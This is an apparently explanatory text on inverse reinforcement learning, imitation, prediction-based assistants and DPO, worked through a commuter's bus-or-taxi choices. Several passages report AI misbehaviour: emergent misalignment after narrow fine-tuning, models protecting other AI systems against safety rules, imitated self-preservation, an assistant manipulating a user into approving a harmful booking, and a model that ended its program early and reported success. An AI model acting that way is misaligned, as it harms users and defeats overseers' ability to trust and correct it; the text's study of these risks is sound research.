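*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) identified a fault in each of these approaches. Feature matching does not settle which of many mixtures to use, as with the commuter's all-taxi weeks. Boltzmann choice can favour one of several equally good routes when a model applies it separately at every junction. For example, three equally good routes might lead from A to B, where one leaves A by its own road and the other two share a road out of A and fork later. A driver who chooses evenly at each junction takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

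Their solution is to assign probabilities to whole paths. Many sets of probabilities reproduce the average features in the demonstrations, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow:

maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

ζ (zeta) is a path, f(ζ) gives the total of each feature along it, and f̃ is the average of those totals in the demonstrations. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution has a familiar form:

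P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. This is Boltzmann choice with β = 1 and entire paths as the options. Equally rewarding paths are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The weights are still unknown. Ziebart and colleagues choose those that make the recorded paths most probable, which means maximising L(θ) = Σ ln P(ζ̃ᵢ | θ) over the demonstrations ζ̃ᵢ. The gradient, meaning the direction in which to change the weights, is (averaged over demonstrations):

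∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

The gradient of L is the average feature content of people's paths minus that of the model's paths. If drivers cover more miles of motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Learning stops when the two averages agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. When each action has only one possible outcome, L also has a single peak, so a learner that keeps increasing L cannot get stuck at a lower one.

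The 2008 version handles chance with an approximation that gives too much weight to lucky outcomes. It makes the probability of an action depend on the average of exp(reward) over the action's outcomes. Suppose one action is equally likely to earn +2 or −2, and another always earns 0. The average of exp(2) and exp(−2) is 3.76, compared with exp(0) = 1, so the model predicts that people will gamble 79% of the time even though both actions have the same average reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, corrects this by letting each choice depend only on what has already happened. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of IRL.

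The 2008 paper also extended IRL from toy worlds to real driving. Its data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers used a fifth of the usable trips to fit 22 weights for features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips.

| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance right |
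|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model is fitted by finding weights that score the demonstrated route clearly above all others, which is a problem when drivers make mistakes. Learning weights by any method accounts for most of the improvement over the fastest route. Assigning probabilities to whole paths rather than to the choice at each junction adds another 1.5 points.

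### Fitting the commuter's weights

The same gradient can be used to estimate how the commuter values money and time. With both weights at zero, the model predicts a bus on half of all days, which gives averages of £7 and 27.5 minutes. The recorded averages are £4 and 35 minutes, so the gradient is −3 for pounds and +7.5 for minutes. The weight on minutes therefore becomes positive, as if the commuter liked spending time on the road. Learning stops at −0.019 per pound and +0.048 per minute, weights that reproduce the 80% bus share exactly.

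The arithmetic is fine, but a single bus share can't divide the reward difference of 1.39 into money and minutes. A second fare supplies another equation. Suppose that on some days the taxi costs £17, and that on those days the commuter takes the bus 95% of the time. Writing a for the cost of a pound and b for the cost of a minute, with β = 1:

10a − 25b = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

15a − 25b = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

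Subtracting the first line from the second gives 5a ≈ 1.56, so a is about 0.31 per pound. Substituting this gives b ≈ 0.069 per minute, so a minute is worth about 22p to this commuter. A different β would rescale both weights but leave the 22p unchanged.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the commuter's choices. If the bus share on expensive days were 94%, the estimated value of a minute would be 20p, and at 93% it would be 17p. With 100 mornings at each fare, the standard error on the weight per pound is about 0.10, a third of the weight. The calculation also assumes that cheap and expensive days are otherwise alike. If taxis cost more when it rains, and the commuter dislikes getting wet, the higher fare will encourage taking the bus while the rain encourages taking a taxi, and the weights will be wrong.

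### Adversarial imitation

All these methods work best when someone has already chosen good features. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon replaced the list of features with a neural network in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's. The learner receives reward for actions that the classifier wrongly classifies as the expert's, and training alternates between the two.

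Suppose the learner currently takes the bus half the time. The best possible classifier, shown equal numbers of the commuter's and the learner's trips, gives a bus trip a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62% chance of being the commuter's, and a taxi trip a 29% chance. The learner therefore does better by taking the bus more often. Once it matches the commuter's 80%, the classifier gives both kinds of trip a 50% chance. The policy is then right, but the classifier's output is the same for bus and taxi, so it can't be used to tell which the commuter prefers.

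The idea has a precedent in feature matching. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's loop as a contest in which a simple classifier tries to tell the imitator from the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula behind both GAIL and maximum causal entropy IRL:

min over r, max over π, of [return of π under r − average return of the demonstrations under r + β⁻¹ × entropy of π]

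For any reward r, the inner part finds the policy that does best, with a bonus for spreading its choices across actions. The outer part then looks for the reward under which the demonstrations come closest to doing as well as that policy. GAIL keeps the policy from this calculation and makes little use of the reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) accordingly groups adversarial methods with behaviour cloning and puts IRL in a separate category.

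### Planning and practice

Planning under each candidate reward makes IRL more expensive than cloning. The amount of repeated work depends on the method.

| Method | Work in each round | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | A full planning problem | A mixture of policies |
| Syed and Schapire | A full planning problem, but with fewer rounds | A mixture of policies |
| Ramachandran and Amir | The value of every action under a new reward | A probability for each reward |
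| Ziebart and colleagues | One sweep backwards and one forwards through the states | Reward weights and a policy |
| GAIL | New trials, then an update of the classifier and the policy | A policy |

The two sweeps made the Pittsburgh experiment feasible, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length and listing them all would be impractical. Ziebart and colleagues first worked backwards, adding up exp(reward) over all routes from each junction to the destination. They then worked forwards to calculate how often each road is visited under the model. To save more time, they compared each taxi route with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives.

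The learner also needs to know what its actions would lead to. A taxi can use a road map, but a kitchen robot needs either a model of the kitchen or permission to practise there. Syed and Schapire sketch a cautious substitute, in which the learner estimates consequences from the expert's records and treats any action the expert rarely took as a dead end. Six of the seven adversarial methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review train by interacting with the environment, while four of their five IRL methods, all from 2022 or later, train on fixed records. IRL therefore no longer requires live practice, but a learner without it needs another source of knowledge about consequences.

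### How many demonstrations IRL needs

Demonstrations also cost money, and until recently, guarantees for IRL had the error falling only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it falls in proportion to 1/n for the entropy-based method above, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A hundred times as many demonstrations then reduces the guaranteed error to about a hundredth, instead of a tenth.

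They measure error in two ways. The first is the squared error in the weights, which counts a mistake more heavily if it changes behaviour more. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less probable the expert's courses of action are under the learned policy than under the expert's own. The commuter's figures follow the same pattern, since four times as many mornings at each fare would halve the standard error on the weight per pound, from 0.10 to 0.05, and so quarter its square. The theorem extends this pattern to long sequences of actions and to worlds with infinitely many states.

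It rests on several assumptions:

- The demonstrations are independent and come from a single policy.
- Someone has chosen the features in advance, and their totals are bounded.
- The learner can compute the best policy for any weights, so it knows how the world responds to actions.
- There are enough demonstrations to pass a threshold that depends on the problem.
- Every possible change to the weights would change the behaviour.

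The commuter's record at a single fare does not satisfy the last of these. Adding 2.5 to the weight on a pound and 1 to the weight on a minute leaves the difference between bus and taxi unchanged, so no number of mornings would distinguish the new weights from the old ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their analysis still works for the combinations of weights that behaviour does determine.

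The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state or any candidate reward to explain the expert perfectly. If no candidate does, the learner still converges at the fast rate on the best available explanation, which may be a poor one. The researchers also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a substantially faster rate when the expert fits the model and outcomes are not random. When outcomes are random, it is not known whether any practical algorithm reaches the best possible rate. The paper contains no experiments.

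In a deterministic world, IRL's guarantee is of order d/n, the same rate that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 for behaviour cloning with a suitably simple policy built from d features. These matching rates give IRL no clear advantage in the number of demonstrations needed, even though an IRL learner knows how the world works and a cloning learner doesn't. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend IRL when the expert's reward is simple but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning when the policy is simple and no available reward produces it.

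### Two claims about rewards

That recommendation bears on Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. Abbeel and Ng say the entire field of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition. Ramachandran and Amir repeat it as a reason to expect IRL to be the most effective way to learn from an expert. The claim combines compactness, meaning that a reward takes less information to write down than a policy, and transfer, meaning that a reward learned in one setting leads to good behaviour in another. Robustness mostly belongs with transfer. A reward can have either property without the other.

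The Pittsburgh experiment is a good example of a reward that is more compact than a policy. The reward has 22 weights, whereas a policy would have to specify a turn at the end of each of 300,000 road segments, for every destination. But 22 weights are enough only because the researchers also supplied the features, the road map and a planning algorithm. Some policies are short as well, such as "always take the bus". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one can even turn a policy directly into a reward by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability (with β = 1). The commuter's reward would then be ln 0.8 = −0.22 for a bus and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for a taxi. This reward explains the record perfectly, but it is exactly as long as the policy it came from. Whether a shorter one exists depends on the task.

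The logarithm reward does not transfer, since it assigns no value to a tram. The two weights that the learner found from a single fare are compact and do give a tram a score, but they put a positive value on time spent travelling. If the bus company introduced a 90-minute service at £2, an assistant with those weights would book it.

Abbeel and Ng's driving styles carried over to new traffic, and the Pittsburgh weights carried over to trips outside the training data. Both results are evidence of modest transfer. The taxi drivers, roads and costs of driving were the same in training and testing, and the researchers did not try the weights in another city.

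## Can a machine skip the reward and copy or predict people?

Inferring a reward takes planning, well-chosen features and a theory of how people choose. A machine could avoid much of this by learning to predict what people do and acting on its predictions. Language models start out this way, since they are first trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote.

### The case for prediction

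The best argument for leaving out the reward is that good predictions already depend on what people want. To predict whether the commuter will still take the bus when the taxi fare falls to £9, a model needs something equivalent to the value the commuter places on their time. Predicting the same person's choices in restaurants, at work and among friends requires many more values like this. A model that predicted all this behaviour well enough would therefore contain a model of the person's preferences, even though nobody had defined a reward.

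Whether a model learns people's preferences by predicting their behaviour depends largely on how well it predicts them. People's choices are partly random, records are finite, and a model can predict ordinary mornings from habit alone. Even if the model does represent preferences internally, its output is a forecast of what the person will do, including their bad habits. An assistant that correctly predicts that a commuter will oversleep shouldn't treat that as a reason to let them.

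In a more ambitious version, designers train a model to predict text, then train it further on questions and answers. When the machine has to act, they give the model a description of the situation and the user's values, and ask which action people will consider best in hindsight. The machine then takes the action given in the model's answer.

This removes the incentive to forge a reward signal, because a model that learns to match a fixed set of answers gains nothing by tampering. But people's judgments in hindsight can be influenced. Suppose one booking would suit the commuter and another would harm them, but the second comes with a message persuading them that it was for the best. If the commuter would approve of whichever booking they got, both bookings are correct predictions of what they would approve.

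### Do predictors acquire goals?

The proposal depends on the predictor having no goals of its own, and its supporters give two reasons to expect this. First, supervised training adjusts a model so that its outputs match recorded answers, and never has the model change the world to match its outputs. Second, programs that pursue goals are a tiny fraction of all programs that make predictions, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

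They also suggest a test in which a person with a pack of cards asks the model whether the next card put on the table will be a heart. The person promises to put down the queen of hearts if the model answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". A model that is trying to be right should answer "yes", which will always be correct, while "no" will be correct only three times in four. A model that only forecasts should supposedly answer "no", because most cards aren't hearts.

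But the right forecast depends on how likely the model is to answer "yes". If that probability is p, the chance of a heart is p + (1 − p)/4, which is more than a half whenever p is more than a third. A model with no goals and no information about what its answer will be (p = 1/2) should put the chance at 62.5% and answer "yes", so that answer does not reveal a goal.

The argument from rarity is also weaker than it looks, because training selects programs that predict human text well rather than picking them at random, and the people who wrote the text had goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think training on such text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. An earlier account of their design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), had listed pre-trained language models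 among systems that are not goal-directed.

The design, called Scientist AI, has two main safeguards. The first is to label most training text as something that someone said. For example, the predictor learns that a certain person said on a certain date that the bus is the best way to travel, rather than reading the claim on its own. It then treats the goals that people express as facts to explain instead of a pattern to continue. The second is that nothing that happens after the designers deploy a prediction can affect training.

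Bengio and colleagues prove that, under these and other assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training favours that coordination. This is the earlier argument from rarity with its assumptions stated, including the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. They set out requirements for the labelling but no finished method of doing it.

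Ordinary language models don't have these safeguards, and supervised training can change their behaviour in ways that go well beyond the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad answers in one narrow field, such as health or car maintenance. It finds that supervised training is enough to cause this, though reinforcement learning can too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its models became misaligned after further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, including one that had behaved much better than the others before this training.

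These results show that a model can acquire harmful tendencies without ever receiving a reward, though they don't show that the models plan towards an outcome. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AI systems. If a machine carries out the actions it predicts a person with goals would take, it makes little practical difference whether the goals are its own.

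### When a copy leaves the expert's path

A machine that copies people can also fail because it makes mistakes. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane never shows the machine how to get back from the verge, so if the machine drifts there, it has no example to follow.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound for behaviour cloning:

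extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T²ε

T is the number of steps in the task, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. ε (epsilon) is the probability that the copy departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert meets. The square appears because the copy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost could be as high as 10. If each mistake spoiled only one step, it would be at most 0.1.

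The quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it has only its own previous output. If the sequence alternates between left and right, one slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip puts the program back in step. With the same figures, their formula gives about 4.7 wrong turns in 100.

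Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a better bound:

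extra cost compared with the expert ≤ uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner's own policies reach, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can steer back from the edge of the road with an added loss of 2, the first term is 0.2. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

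DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training and somewhere for the learner to make mistakes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, reduce the number of questions by having the imitator ask only when it is unsure. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, if it allows 75% for the bus and 15% for a taxi, it asks the commuter on the remaining 10% of mornings. The questions quickly become rarer, and the method doesn't require the environment to restart after each attempt.

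Developers now train commercial language models with on-policy distillation, a relative of DAgger in which a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next word. *CoRD* (2026) finds that the student starts out 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher in situations the teacher reaches than in situations the student reaches itself, and that on-policy distillation leaves most of that gap in place.

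### Why cloning often works anyway

For years the T² bound made cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem came from how researchers had measured error. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the logarithm of 1/p when it gave probability p to the action the expert took. This is already the usual way to train language models. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

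shortfall in reward ≤ 8 · R_max · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

R_max is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound, so with 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.085 whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

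This does not contradict the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues look at the chance that the copy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. The two face the same situations until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the copy's. A longer demonstration also tends to reveal the errors of a candidate policy that rarely errs at each step, which makes up for the extra chances to go wrong.

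If every step can earn a reward, R_max grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². The researchers prove that in this case no method can improve on that rate for every set of candidate policies, even if it can query the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse as tasks got longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

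The proof assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that the same policy, or at least the same set of parameters, applies at every step. DAgger can still help when each step has its own rule. If the expert's choices are partly random, like the commuter's, the guaranteed error falls only with 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² if rewards can come at every step.

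Copying an expert is harder when actions are continuous, because a copy can choose exactly the same word as the expert but not exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. In the proof's construction, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that keep one stable destabilise the other. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's records and produces a smooth, simple policy, including inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) without further practice. In one simulation, doing nothing eventually worked better than any learned policy.

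Simchowitz and colleagues also find that the problem shrinks if the policy commits to several actions at a time, or if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

More data doesn't help if the record omits something the expert could see. If the commuter takes taxis exactly when it rains and the record leaves out the weather, a copy takes a taxi on a random 20% of mornings, so its choice matches the commuter's on only 68% of all mornings (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) proposes using the history of earlier steps to recover some of the missing information. That would help if yesterday's journey gave a clue to today's weather.

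### When many answers are right

Foster and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if the set of candidate policies is small. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that this is a strong assumption when a question has many correct answers. A mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. The rule for whether a solution is correct may be simple even if nobody could describe how a particular student chooses among them.

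They therefore compare the assumption that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small set with the assumption that the reward function, which scores each answer, belongs to a known, small set R.

If the demonstrator always answers correctly, assuming a small set of possible rewards is a weaker assumption than assuming a small set of possible policies. We can turn any policy into a reward that gives 1 to every answer the policy might produce and 0 to the rest. A thousand policies therefore give at most a thousand rewards, so a method that works for any small set of rewards also works for any small set of policies. The reverse is not true. With 1,000 questions and two correct answers to each, a single reward fits 3^1000 policies, even counting only those that, for each question, always give one answer, always give the other or choose evenly between them.

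A small example shows how the usual training method can then fail. Suppose the commuter has switched to the train and has booked the 8:00 every morning. The assistant considers two explanations:

- The commuter is happy with the 8:00 or any of nine earlier trains.
- The commuter is happy with the 8:00 or any of ten later trains.

The second explanation is true. If the assistant assumes that the commuter picks at random among acceptable trains, each booking of the 8:00 has probability 1/10 under the first explanation and 1/11 under the second. Under maximum likelihood, the assistant chooses the explanation that makes the record most probable, which is the first. More bookings only make it more confident in this mistake. After 100 mornings, the record is (11/10)^100, or about 13,800, times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. The assistant then picks at random from the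 first ten trains, and nine times in ten it books one that is too early.

If we drop the assumption of random picking and allow any policy that sticks to acceptable options, a policy can fit the record as well as any other and still be wrong on most journeys. Suppose the assistant has a record of 100 different journeys, all by bus, and is unsure whether the commuter accepts only buses or both buses and taxis. A policy that takes the bus on those 100 journeys and a taxi on every other journey makes the record as probable as any policy could. If there are 10,000 possible journeys and the commuter accepts only buses, that policy is right on 1% of them.

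A policy that always takes the bus has the same likelihood, so in this second failure, likelihood can't distinguish the right policy from the wrong one. In practice, the way a neural network generalises might still lead it to the right one.

Joshi and colleagues offer a learner that doesn't have to decide which reward is right. It gives every candidate reward a weight of 1 and chooses the answer that has the most total weight behind it. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, but never finds out whether its own was correct, and updates the weights:

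- If a reward rejects the demonstrator's answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If a reward accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
- If a reward accepts both, its weight stays the same.

In the train example, the learner is correct from the first morning onward. The 8:00 is acceptable under both rewards, so it has a weight of 2, while every other train has a weight of 1.

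The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. It always gives the answer with the most total weight, so doubling never adds more weight than the first rule removes, and the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true reward always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|. With 1,000 candidate rewards, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it faces. A simple majority vote among the rewards that fit the record can make 499 or more mistakes.

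With |R| candidate rewards and m demonstrations on randomly drawn questions, the error is of order log|R|/m. For a million candidate rewards and 10,000 demonstrations, the error is below 4% with 95% confidence. The number of correct answers makes no difference. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner still approaches the demonstrator's performance, but more slowly.

Like Syed and Schapire's method, this learner aims to do well under every reward that might be true, without inferring which one is. Joshi and colleagues regard this as an easier task than IRL or cloning. For example, if every answer to every question were correct, a learner would need no data to answer correctly, but if there were unlimited questions, it could never learn exactly which answers a particular demonstrator prefers.

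The result strengthens the case for assuming a simple reward exists, but the method is not yet practical. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate reward, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a network. The researchers leave open whether a similar method could replace cloning in training language models.

### Can a copy do better than its source?

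*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the common objection to imitation that a copy can be no better than its source, but notes that a copy can act faster and smooth out a person's inconsistencies. The commuter's trips score −11 on average, since 80% are bus rides at −10 and 20% are taxi rides at −15. An assistant that always takes the commuter's most frequent choice, the bus, scores −10. It does better than the commuter only because that choice is the right one.

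*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that prediction can go further than imitation, because a predictor could forecast the work of a person who doesn't exist yet, such as a researcher in a more advanced future. It still couldn't exceed what some conceivable human could produce. Supporters of the hindsight proposal would add training questions that nobody can answer at the time, such as what the temperature will be in four months, and fill in the answers later. This could make a model better than people at forecasting consequences, but people would still decide which consequences count as good.

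In 2017 researchers at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and whose only reward signal was whether it won or lost. They also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. So predicting good players more accurately doesn't guarantee better play. Unlike Go, though, the commuter's mornings have no rules that determine success.

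Some of the work language models do has similar rules. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to train its R1 model. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the program supplies the reward directly, nobody has to fit a reward model.

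Henry's system combines checking with cloning. A model attempts a set of problems, a program keeps the correct attempts, and the model then trains on them as if they were demonstrations. One small model improved from 13.3% to 38.9% on scheduling problems, while another fell from 41.7% to 36.1%. Most comparisons used a single run and five problems per difficulty level, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, the method shows how a model can improve by copying, provided that something other than the model selects what it copies.

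Replacing a learned reward model with an exact checker eliminates reward hacking only if the checker tests everything that matters. Henry says the replacement eliminates it "by construction", but an automatic checker also tested the OpenAI model that ended its program early and reported success.

### How far can reward go?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to learn to see, remember and plan. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single reward number is not enough, because an agent often has to balance several conflicting aims.

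Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) applies similar reasoning to current AI. They argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's feedback would adjust how the agent combined these measures. They expect people could often correct a bad reward gradually, as signs of dissatisfaction appeared. Steven Byrnes replied the same year that this leaves the main technical problem unsolved, because nobody knows which reward of this kind would keep a very capable agent from turning against its users.

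AlphaGo Zero supports Silver and Sutton's claim that reward is enough to make a machine capable, at least where the score is exact. It doesn't show how to choose a score for a person's life. Even if they are right, someone still has to find out what the commuter wants from the machine, because an agent that learned from step counts might become extremely good at getting the commuter to walk, including on days when they should rest.

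### Acting as a person would, or as the person wants

Copying has a related problem, because how people act differs from how they want a machine to treat them. The commuter may read their own diary on the train, but that isn't evidence that they want the assistant to read it. They may also bargain hard with a taxi driver, but would not want the assistant to bargain that way with them.

Demonstrations from a human assistant would be closer to what the machine should learn, since they show someone serving the commuter. But human assistants have interests of their own. They ask for pay rises and may object to being dismissed, and a machine that copied them faithfully might object to being switched off.

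Predicting what people will consider best in hindsight is an improvement, because it concerns the user's opinion of what the machine did. But if an assistant chooses between a bus, a taxi and a tram by predicting how much the commuter will approve of each and picking the highest, those predictions amount to a reward function. A predictor could name the best action directly, without scoring each option, but it would still have to learn from people's judgements of what was best.

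The proposal leaves out training that rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, which removes one incentive to manipulate people. But an assistant that picks the option with the highest predicted approval will still tend to pick options whose approval the predictor has overestimated. It may also pick the harmful booking with the persuasive message, because the predictor correctly predicts that the commuter will approve of it.

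## When people compare outputs, is a separate reward model needed?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Under ideal conditions it reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model first, but in practice the results often differ. In controlled experiments on language models, methods with a reward model have mostly done better, although DPO should do better under some conditions.

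### How the reward cancels

Both methods pursue the same objective. Developers start with a model that has already been through supervised training, and they want to improve it without losing what it learned. They therefore look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output and r is the reward. The reference policy π_ref is the model before this stage. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of ln(π / π_ref) over the outputs that π produces, and it grows as π moves away from the reference. λ (lambda), which many papers write as β, controls how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those in its training data.

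In RLHF, r is the fitted reward model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called PPO, searches for π. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the fitting and the search:

1. Solve the objective on paper. Let π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over every possible output that makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the objective then equals λ ln Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is π*.
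2. Rearrange the formula to give the reward: r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x). This can't be used directly, because nobody can add up a term for every text a language model might write.
3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so λ ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels.
4. Replace π* with the policy being trained, and adjust its parameters until the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible.

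The third step leaves a formula with no reward in it:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ ln(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − λ ln(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))))

Suppose the commuter's assistant starts by booking buses and taxis equally often, λ is 1, and the commuter prefers the bus in 80 of 100 comparisons. The best fit makes ln(π(bus)/0.5) − ln(π(taxi)/0.5) equal to ln 4, so the assistant books the bus 80% of the time. RLHF would first fit a reward difference of ln 4 and then arrive at the same 80%. If λ is 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference is smaller, and the assistant books the bus 94% of the time.

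The result also depends on the starting point. With λ = 1, an assistant that began by booking taxis 90% of the time would end up booking the bus on only 31% of mornings, even though the commuter prefers the bus four times out of five. RLHF would give the same result, because the objective rewards staying close to the reference.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how badly the current policy ranks the pair. Every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training. The weight falls to 0.2 once the policy favours the preferred output by ln 4, and rises to 0.8 if it favours the rejected one by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make a language model degenerate.

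### The reward that stays in the policy

The subtitle of the DPO paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". After training, the trained model and the reference model can be used to score an output by computing λ ln(π / π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, scores of this form can represent any reward function, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy, so it doesn't matter when choosing between answers to one prompt. However, the scores can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

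DPO therefore removes the separate reward model but still assumes that some reward explains people's comparisons. For the commuter, the score is again 1.39 in favour of the bus.

DPO's first results were good. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won 61% of these comparisons and PPO's won 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, DPO got more reward than PPO for the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO received the true reward.

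### Total reward or departures from the best course

DPO treats a whole output as one choice. When a machine acts over many steps, people usually compare short clips of its behaviour, and it is less obvious what they are judging.

The usual assumption is that people judge clips by partial return, the total reward within each clip. Suppose one clip shows a person paying £2 and riding the bus for ten minutes, and another shows the same person spending ten minutes on their phone before setting off. If a minute is worth 20p, the first clip has a partial return of −2 − 2 = −4 and the second has −2. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the bus clip only 12% of the time, even though only that clip shows the person getting closer to work.

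The alternative is that people judge regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available one:

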